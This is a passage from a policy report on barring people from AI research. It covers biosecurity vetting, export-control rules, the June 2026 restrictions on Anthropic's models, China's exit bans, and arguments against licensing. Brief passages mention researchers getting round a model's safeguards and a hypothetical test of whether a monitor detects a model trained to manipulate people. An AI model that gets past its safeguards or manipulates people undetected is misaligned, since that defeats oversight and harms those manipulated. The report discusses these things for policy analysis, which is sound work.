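Officials must refuse anyone to whom these grounds apply. They may also refuse someone, even without a conviction, if an intelligence or police agency reasonably suspects that person of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts for up to three years, and officials can cancel it sooner. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal and stays barred in the meantime.

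A restricted person who possesses, ships or receives a listed agent commits an offence under the U.S. Code. According to a U.S. House report, the maximum sentence is ten years and the offence dates from the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Federal Select Agent Program refuses very few people. In 2024 it granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals and refused 18 people, roughly one refusal for every 234 approvals. At the end of the year, 8,902 people had approval. Seven of the 18 people refused were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four appealed and lost. The program had refused between 10 and 30 people a year since 2015. The low number may mean that the check deters people from applying, that laboratories seldom put forward anyone who would fail, or that the check catches little. It is not possible to tell which from these figures.

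### He Jiankui

China's best-known disqualification of a scientist came after the harm was done. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited at the embryo stage to try to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. China had no specific crime of implanting edited embryos at the time, though legislators added one afterwards, so prosecutors relied on the requirement that doctors hold a personal licence. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally because none of them was qualified as a doctor.

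The bans that followed were for life but fairly narrow. Health officials barred him from working in assisted reproduction. Science officials barred him from applying for publicly funded research projects or for the permits required in China to work with human genetic material. Neither ban kept him out of biology altogether, and after leaving prison in 2022 he set up a laboratory in Beijing to develop a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In 2023 he proposed new embryo experiments, in mice and then in human embryos that could not develop into babies, to study a mutation that might protect against Alzheimer's disease.

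Losing access to fertility clinics is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to produce edited babies, because he needs patients, embryos and a doctor to implant them. The lifetime bans therefore make a second attempt harder, but they came after the first, which controls on clinic access had failed to prevent in 2018. According to Xinhua, the court found that the three had forged ethics approval papers.

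### Germs can be locked up and code can't

The select-agent rules depend on controlling access to a physical object. A laboratory may let a restricted person into the room if an approved colleague escorts them and the germs are locked away. When officials withdraw someone's approval, the laboratory collects their keys or changes the locks. An AI engineer who loses a licence still has a laptop, remembers the techniques and can download thousands of published models. By Sharma's own account, the founder of Clearview had no real engineering talent and used public code and research papers to work out how to build the product.

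Officials could check licences at some points in the development and sale of AI. Clearview sold its product, and a business with customers is about as visible as a clinic. The operator of a data centre could refuse to start a frontier training run without a licensed engineer's approval. That check would be the closest equivalent to the select-agent rules, but Sharma's licence applies to commercial products, so a company that trained a powerful model purely for research might not need one. The same exemption covers someone who publishes a dangerous model for free.

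The more serious problem is that a competent person can have dangerous aims. An exam would have stopped some of the people who built the Covid tools, but it would not stop a gifted engineer who wanted to build superintelligence, and might give that engineer a useful credential. Security checks screen for dangerous aims more directly, but a records search finds only what is already on record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an experienced Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists still question the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the sort of expert a licensing board would readily have approved.

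Sharma could fairly answer that a profession judges conduct as well as skill. American doctors' ethical rules forbid them to assist in torture, and a board of AI engineers could likewise declare work towards superintelligence to be malpractice. But the customary care standard protects any view that responsible experts share. Many leading engineers believe they can build superintelligence safely, and some of the most skilled are trying to do so now. The profession would have to agree that this work was wrong before a tribunal could strike anyone off for it.

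## The case for excluding people by nationality or security risk

Security officials worry more about who else might obtain an AI engineer's work than about what the engineer wants to build. A developer can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model, yet the weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few portable drives. Much of the remaining value is knowledge of which methods work at large scale, which engineers carry in their heads. One person who took both to a rival state could save it a great deal of time and money.

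In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China.

People can also pass on secrets without copying a file. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs most American export controls, wrote in its pre-2013 *Deemed Export FAQs* that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

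The argument for judging people by nationality is more about pressure than loyalty. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials in Beijing can threaten an engineer's relatives at home. The engineer may have a clean record and no wish to spy, and an employer cannot check for a threat that nobody has made yet. It may therefore seem safest to keep citizens of a few hostile states away from the most sensitive work. But many spies have been citizens of the country they spied on. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both American citizens with security clearances, sold secrets to Moscow for years.

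### How the deemed-export rule works

American law already takes nationality into account when a company shares controlled technology. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) and the older FAQs, an employer has to work through five questions:

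1. Is the information controlled? The rule covers source code and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Most of the items that matter are on the Commerce Control List.
2. Is the recipient a foreign person? Citizens, green-card holders and protected refugees are not. Everyone else is, including students and tourists.
3. Which country counts? It is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain therefore counts as British.
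4. Would the company need a licence to send the same information to that country? If not, it can go ahead.
5. Does an exception apply? Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but Chinese citizens have no comparable one.

A release can happen when someone reads a document, discusses a design or inspects a machine closely enough to learn how it works. Published information is exempt, and so is fundamental research, meaning research that scientists would ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can therefore usually work on a new training method and publish it without a licence, but a Chinese engineer doing similar work in secret at a company would need one if the method were on the control list.

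The rule restricts access to technology rather than hiring. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company wants to employ an Indian citizen who spent three years at an Indian organisation on a US trade blacklist. The company may hire him if he has permission to work. It needs a licence only before it shows him listed technology that would require a licence for export to India. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and asylum holders on the mistaken ground that export law forbade hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

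### Licences and control plans

Each licence covers one person, and the bureau sends back any application that lists more. The employer has to supply the person's passport, visa and work permit, and describe the job more precisely than "for research purposes". The employer also attaches an unusually thorough résumé, covering degrees, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation for every gap. Officials use the résumé to judge whether the technology might reach someone else.

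The bureau's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of that and the employer accepts its conditions. The employer must then report every year on the person's visa and job. If the person leaves, the employer should say where they went, if it knows. The licence is valid only while the person may legally work in the United States, and they no longer need it once they get a green card. This exemption is convenient for the engineer but odd as a security measure, since a green card does not protect relatives in China from pressure.

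The employer also has to show the bureau its technology control plan, the internal rules about who may see what. The bureau looks for six parts: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. In a chip factory, the plan may include locked rooms and a record of who opened which file.

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel argue that AI companies need a different kind of record, a log of what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. A model can generate controlled information that was not in any stored file, so an employee with access to an unreleased model might obtain such information by asking for it.

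### Stricter rules for weapons

The State Department controls weapons, and technical data about them, under the separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, releasing such data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency. The State Department would therefore treat a former Chinese citizen who is now British as both British and Chinese, while the Commerce Department would treat her only as British.

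That would usually be enough to exclude her. NASA's *ITAR Proscribed Countries* explains that the United States generally refuses arms-export licences for countries on a special list, and that its policy is to deny them for Chinese nationals.

These rules can apply to an AI company even if it does not make weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, testers ask it for help, and a good enough answer might itself be controlled technical data. The company cannot always know beforehand whether an answer will be controlled. Khawam and Schnabel think companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some of these tests, though not from models in general. Those exclusions would make safety testing harder.

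One of the arms rules relies less on nationality. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* lets foreign organisations that receive American defence goods screen employees from other countries for "substantive contacts" with the listed countries, such as regular travel, a home, a salary or business ties there. Nationality does not by itself rule anyone out. The exemption does not cover an AI company in California, but it shows that even arms regulators sometimes consider a person's actual ties to a country.

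### The letter of 12 June 2026

In early June 2026, it was unclear whether any of these rules covered access to an AI model. The Biden administration had written a rule to control model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a much smaller group. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was particularly good at finding flaws in software. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards.

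On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the text, reports that Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Cyber Security News, a trade outlet, listed the transactions that needed a licence, including sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil, even an Anthropic employee.

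The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Businesses that had built the two models into their own software had to find out which tools were affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them that a foreign employee could be using a controlled model indirectly, through a coding program or an automated system that sent it requests.

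Anthropic complied but objected. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude for the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who complained about how the company had responded to the vulnerability. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and that the controls followed within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).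 Neither account involves a leak by a foreign employee, so Anthropic's foreign staff lost access because of a dispute about the company's conduct.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, warning that the order could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). Members of Congress also had questions about the order, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called a significant new application of export powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

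Lutnick began to ease the restrictions on 26 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a second letter in which he let listed trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick citing "significant progress" in daily talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on releases.

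On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly covered deemed exports, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic's foreign employees had therefore needed a licence for two weeks to use Mythos 5 and for eighteen days to use Fable 5.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

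Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau tell a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person. Although the order was based on the risk from Chinese and Russian spies, it also covered people such as a Canadian accountant.

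It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model online receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that they probably do not. A customer gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it.

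The Commerce Department's best reply is that someone could distill a model by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every conversation with a model a controlled release if the chance of reconstructing source code from object code does not make releasing object code a controlled release.

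Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over such use, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

The government has a better argument for restricting some of Anthropic's employees than for restricting its customers. An engineer who handles the weights has access to the entire working model, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that this is probably a release of technology. An order limited to those engineers would have been much easier to defend than one covering hundreds of millions of customers, and closer to the original concern about people who can take secrets out of the company.

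Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

### Could it happen to the whole industry?

Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that administration officials had floated a broader ban, which would bar foreign employees at all American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the June executive order. The government has not published any such proposal.

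No later directive against foreign AI staff appears to have become public by December 2026. This offers limited reassurance, because the bureau can send "is informed" letters confidentially, and the June letter became known only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. In October, Michael agreed when asked that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and mentioned limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology as an example. If officials use export controls that way, foreign engineers could lose access to their work whenever their employer has a dispute with the government.

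### Vetting people one at a time

Khawam and Schnabel think a general ban would damage the lead it was supposed to protect. They cite Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also cite the think tank MacroPolo, whose latest Global AI Talent Tracker found that 38 per cent of people who publish at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Of the researchers educated in China, 72 per cent worked at American institutions.

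These figures show how much immigrants have contributed to American AI, but not how many people a ban would exclude. Many researchers born or educated abroad now have green cards or American citizenship, and the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. Some of those educated abroad may always have been American. A ban could still lead researchers it did not cover to work elsewhere, if they concluded that they would always be under suspicion.

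Khawam and Schnabel would vet employees according to the damage each could do:

- For most staff, the company would check immigration status and search government lists of restricted people.
- Staff who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also undergo a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance, including a detailed questionnaire, checks on their finances and foreign ties, and continued monitoring.

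If a job still required controlled technology, the company would apply for a licence and keep the employee away from that technology in the meantime.

Vetting people according to their access is more sensible than banning them by nationality. An American who can copy the weights would face much closer scrutiny than a Chinese designer who works on the website. Vetting can still fail, as it did with Ames and Hanssen, who passed their checks. It also doesn't solve the problem of pressure through relatives abroad. A review of contacts would show that an engineer has family in China, but most Chinese engineers do, so an examiner who treated that as disqualifying would in effect restore the nationality ban.

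California law creates a practical obstacle to vetting staff, and most frontier companies have their headquarters there. When an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

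Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the California rules. The government could keep the sensitive information and advise the company only on whether to give someone access. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security lists help with "personnel vetting" among the things agencies can offer AI companies. Alternatively, Congress could override the California rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

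Either approach would leave the employee in a weak position. When officials deny someone access to dangerous germs, that person at least has 180 days to appeal. An engineer whose employer receives a confidential warning might never learn that she lost the job because of mistaken identity or an old conference trip. If the government gives the advice, it should also have to offer a way to challenge it.

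### Visas and the national laboratories

The government can exclude people earlier by refusing to let them into the country. In 2020 Trump signed a proclamation, which Joe Biden kept, that bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

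Some limits on foreign workers have little to do with espionage. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. He justified the charge mainly as protection for American workers, and it applied to Canadian and Chinese citizens alike. A refused applicant can still do AI research in Toronto or Beijing, and economists have measured the extent to which companies follow such workers abroad.

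Other proposals concern the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that about 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens had access to the laboratories or their information in fiscal year 2023. Congress has since barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear-weapons laboratories unless they get a waiver. Senator Tom Cotton wants to apply a similar ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries.

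The case for excluding people by nationality or security risk is strong at a weapons laboratory and weaker at one that mainly does open science. Keeping a Chinese physicist out of an experiment protects little if the team will publish the results anyway. Supporters would answer that a visitor also meets people, learns which projects are going badly and may get access to the computers.

### China controls the exit

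China has the opposite worry, that its own experts will take their knowledge abroad. Its main published measure is a regulation by the State Council, the country's cabinet. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, dates it to 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) includes the Chinese text and an English translation.

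Article 4 allows officials to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control, the import and export of technology, or similar matters, in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article lets the commerce ministry and other departments decide this without a court order. It limits exit bans for crimes abroad or passport fraud to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for technology cases.

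Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons for the ban and explain how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might not learn of the ban until they reach the airport.

Readers disagree about how broad the technology clause is. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, describes the clause as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security might be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export law. The published wording is narrower because it requires a violation of some rule, but it does not list all the rules that count. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn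 the clause's scope only from actual cases.

The regulation does not mention AI. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected it to apply to fields such as batteries, solar panels and rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Foreign companies had been recruiting Chinese engineers in those industries to help build competing factories. Parts of China had already tried stricter measures on rare-earth specialists. They could not join a similar company abroad for three years after leaving their jobs, and their families had to apply well in advance to travel overseas. Separate rules on overseas investment, in force since 1 July, bar investors from moving controlled technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance.

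The evidence about AI engineers comes mostly from anonymous sources. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, summarises a Bloomberg report of 28 September. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in the year. China had previously applied such limits mainly to executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics.

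According to the same sources, officials had recently told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to every family. If the reports are right, these people need permission without having violated anything, so Article 4 cannot fully explain the requirement.

### The Manus case

Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. In March 2026, six months before the new exit rules took effect, the Chinese authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to press reports that CISTEC cites. In April they demanded that the companies undo the sale, and Meta has begun to separate its operations and data from Manus's.

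The case shows how much power a government can have over a company that has moved abroad if its founders still travel home. China also has powers over foreign investment and technology exports, so the case does not prove that an exit ban alone can reverse a purchase. 黃 notes that there is also no evidence that Manus prompted the reported limits on families.

Such limits could also backfire. According to Bloomberg, young engineers might have to choose early between sensitive work in China and a career abroad. An engineer who expects to need permission to go abroad later in his career has a reason to leave while he is young, before the limits apply to him.

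### What an excluded engineer could still do

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco from the earlier examples is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa. Another letter like the one in June would bar her from the model it named, but she could still work on her employer's other models. If the government barred foreign staff from frontier models at every American company, she would probably lose her job. She could still join a university, work on smaller models, or go home, where DeepSeek might be eager to hire her. If she became one of its leading researchers, she might need permission to take a holiday abroad, but the Chinese government would want her to keep working.

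None of this would satisfy a campaigner who fears superintelligence, because both governments want AI development to continue. The United States restricts who can see a particular technology, while China uses exit rules to try to keep experts with their employers.

Export law still exempts the doctoral student's method for cheaper training if she intends to publish it. If she is foreign, losing her visa is the more serious risk, because she would lose access to the university's chips and her supervisor. The hobbyist has even less to fear from export law, since the model he downloaded is already public. An exit ban would not stop his work, because he can do it on his computer at home.

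## The case against any legal bar on researchers

Some critics of AI regulation would let anyone do AI research, whatever their training, nationality or aims. They include civil libertarians, free-market groups and open-source programmers. Most would still punish people who use AI to hurt someone, but they don't want the state to decide in advance who may do the research.

### Freedom to study and to choose one's work

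Studying a question does not by itself hurt anyone, and people care a great deal about choosing what to do with their lives. So a government should need a much better reason to stop someone from doing research than to stop them from selling a dangerous product. Many governments have accepted a version of this principle. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, commits its members to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" and the right to earn a living by freely chosen work. China and Britain have ratified it, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not.

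Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls restricting knowledge "a very dangerous idea in general". In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he argues that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing because the Soviet Union got the bomb's design anyway. That goes too far, because the Soviets got it through spies, and secrecy may still have held back countries without well-placed spies.

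In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (The New York Times, 2026), an interview with Ezra Klein, Dean Ball says that deciding what a model will value and refuse to do is a kind of speech. Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later became a critic, thinks private developers should make those decisions and hopes that different companies will build different moral philosophies into their models. American courts have protected some computer code as speech, but that does not settle how they would treat a ban on AI research.

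People who favour restrictions reply that freedom of research has never been absolute. American law already bans developing germs as weapons and keeps some people out of laboratories that hold anthrax. The UN treaty also allows legal limits that promote the general welfare. But the weapons law leaves biologists free to do almost any other biology, whereas a bar on a person can shut them out of most of a field before they have done anything wrong. Because free inquiry is valuable, people who want such a bar bear the burden of proof, which campaigners who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think they have met.

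### Is AI research just mathematics?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of numbers, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this many times. Training uses calculus to work out how to adjust the numbers in those tables. Undergraduates learn most of this mathematics, and programmers use the same multiplication in video games and weather forecasts.

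Lawmakers who wanted to bar people from AI research would have to specify which mathematics they meant. Suppose a mathematician who cares only about weather forecasts, and may never have read a paper about AI, finds a faster way to multiply tables of numbers. The method would also make AI cheaper to train, so it would probably count as restricted research under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

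The reply is that nerve gas is ordinary chemistry too, and lawmakers can single out dangerous work by its purpose, as Alex Sobel's bill does, or by its scale, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. Horowitz partly concedes this when he complains that the government might tell people they "can't do enough math". A cap on training runs would limit the amount of calculation, but anyone could still learn, teach and publish linear algebra. The mathematician's case is a good reason not to ban ideas, but it gives governments little reason to allow training runs of any size.

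### Marc Andreessen's White House meeting

Andreessen says that officials he and Horowitz met at the Biden White House in May 2024 were prepared to restrict the mathematics behind AI. Both men have described the conversation several times since.

Andreessen told the story in July 2024, when the two endorsed Donald Trump. In his account, which he called "verbatim", the official said that the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets in the nuclear era, that the research had "vanished", and that officials would do the same to any area of maths they thought was "leading in a bad direction" (Fortune, 2024). He later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had advised him not to bother starting AI companies, because the government would control a small number of large ones (Grabien, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*). In January 2025 he told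 Ross Douthat of the New York Times that the official had spoken of classifying maths or AI "if we need to" (reprinted in Mind Matters, *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*).

Horowitz gave a milder version in the 2026 interview. He said he had warned that restricting models meant outlawing some mathematics, and the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," adding that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

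Both men recall an official comparing AI to classified physics and claiming that the government could classify AI too. They differ on whether this was a threat, a fallback or only a claim about the government's powers. Andreessen's claim to be quoting the official verbatim is hard to accept, since he gave different words six months later. Neither man names the speaker in these accounts. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes their list of officials they had met, including the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but nothing in the list links any of them to the remark.

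No official from the meeting appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark. Just before leaving office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI development was taking place outside government and the security clearance system. Seven months later, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he again described AI as a technology led by private companies. These statements suggest that he had no plan to classify the field, but they don't address the remark.

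Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has disputed the related claim that officials wanted only a few companies to build AI. "I don't think it's true," he said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, adding that he had been in a room with officials and other companies and heard nothing like it. Altman may have attended different meetings, and OpenAI would presumably have been one of those few companies. Andreessen also has a stake in the matter. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* notes that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. He now sits on Trump's council of science advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

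The Biden administration's published policies show no such plan. A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs but did not forbid them. In July 2024, two months after the meeting, the Commerce Department advised against restricting openly published models for the time being. Its later rule on exporting model weights exempted published ones.

The comparison with physics is also misleading. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret, even if a private scientist developed it, but universities kept teaching nuclear physics and publishing papers about it. Biden would probably have needed a new law to make a private company's AI algorithms secret, because the general classification rules in 2024 covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled. However, the directive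 against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how much officials may try to do with export controls instead.

### Political abuse and protected incumbents

An official with the power to decide who works on AI can use it to punish opponents. Critics can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, in which the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models to analyse commercially available data on Americans in bulk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would cancel its contract and label it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Ball thought the Pentagon was entitled to cancel the contract, but he called the attempt to destroy the company's other business "a kind of political assassination".

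Some officials also attacked the company's politics. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump called its staff "leftwing nut jobs" and that Hegseth called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "an ideological lunatic". In June Trump told Axios (2026) that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, "but a week ago, maybe". If a president who changes his mind that quickly also controlled engineers' licences, American engineers would be as vulnerable to such disputes as Anthropic's foreign staff were that month.

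The worry crosses party lines. In 2023, under President Biden, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, which asked whether officials would license a chatbot from a conservative search engine. The article also objects that licensing protects established companies. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI. OpenAI could easily pay the costs of complying, but a start-up might stay small to avoid them.

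Tom Wheeler favours much more regulation than Americans for Prosperity does, but he shares this objection. As chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, he oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcasting licences were meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them.

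Wheeler and Americans for Prosperity were writing about licences for companies and products. Chinmayi Sharma's personal licence would avoid part of the problem because it would move with the engineer, but it could also protect insiders. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, cites research showing that occupational licensing makes it harder for workers to enter a new field. The share of American workers who need a licence rose from 5 per cent in 1960 to 25 per cent by 2020. The institute would prefer private organisations to certify people's competence. Employers could then favour certified engineers, but working without a certificate would be legal.

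Ball thinks the United States already has a form of licensing for frontier models, with no published standard for getting approval. Soon after the June directive, the government also asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". A later Techdirt article reports that start-ups and outside researchers don't know the government's testing criteria, which may favour large companies.

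Supporters of restriction answer that power will also become concentrated if governments do nothing. Very few companies can afford to train frontier models, and voters did not choose the people who run them. Amodei told Klein in 2024 that there was "something undemocratic" about so much power ending up in private hands. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, considers it intolerable for an AI company to become a power independent of the American government. Ball replies that Thompson's view leads logically to nationalisation. He would rather have markets and courts restrain companies, because the state's monopoly on legitimate violence makes it the worst candidate to control AI alone.

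The critics have good reason to fear abuse, but the absence of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic, because officials used procurement and export powers they already had. An engineer might be safer under a law with published grounds for refusal and a prompt appeal than under the unpredictable use of old powers. Concentration of power, however, is a poor reason to bar individuals. A company's power over AI comes largely from its chips and money, and it would keep both if the government excluded some of its engineers.

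### Losing the people who find faults

Finding faults in AI systems takes much the same skills as building them, and often the same access. A rule that excludes people can therefore shut out defenders as easily as spies. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* reports that the June directive cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of advanced models, from Mythos. The National Security Agency had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its classified networks.

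A criminal ban could also cover safety research. Suppose a safety researcher trains a small model to manipulate people without human direction, to test whether a monitoring program detects it. Under ControlAI's draft bill, she would appear to risk a life sentence.

Open-source software also lets outsiders look for faults without asking the developer's permission. Wheeler welcomes open models for medical research and for the competition they bring, but he calls them double-edged because anyone can modify them for harmful purposes.

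Supporters of restriction would exempt defenders. Governments could vet AI testers as they already vet scientists who work with anthrax. Campaigners for a full ban add that the world would need fewer testers if nobody built dangerous systems. That is true if the ban works nearly everywhere, but any developers who continue in secret will have fewer outsiders checking their work. Exemptions also depend on officials recognising useful research in advance, and a hobbyist who stumbles on a serious fault would not have applied for an exemption.

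### Liability, rules on use and rules on products

Andreessen and Horowitz want governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. Under their approach, someone who used a model to defraud pensioners would face the same fraud charges as someone who did it without one. Americans for Prosperity thinks existing law is enough for now, and points out that four federal agencies promised in 2023 to enforce their rules against AI companies.

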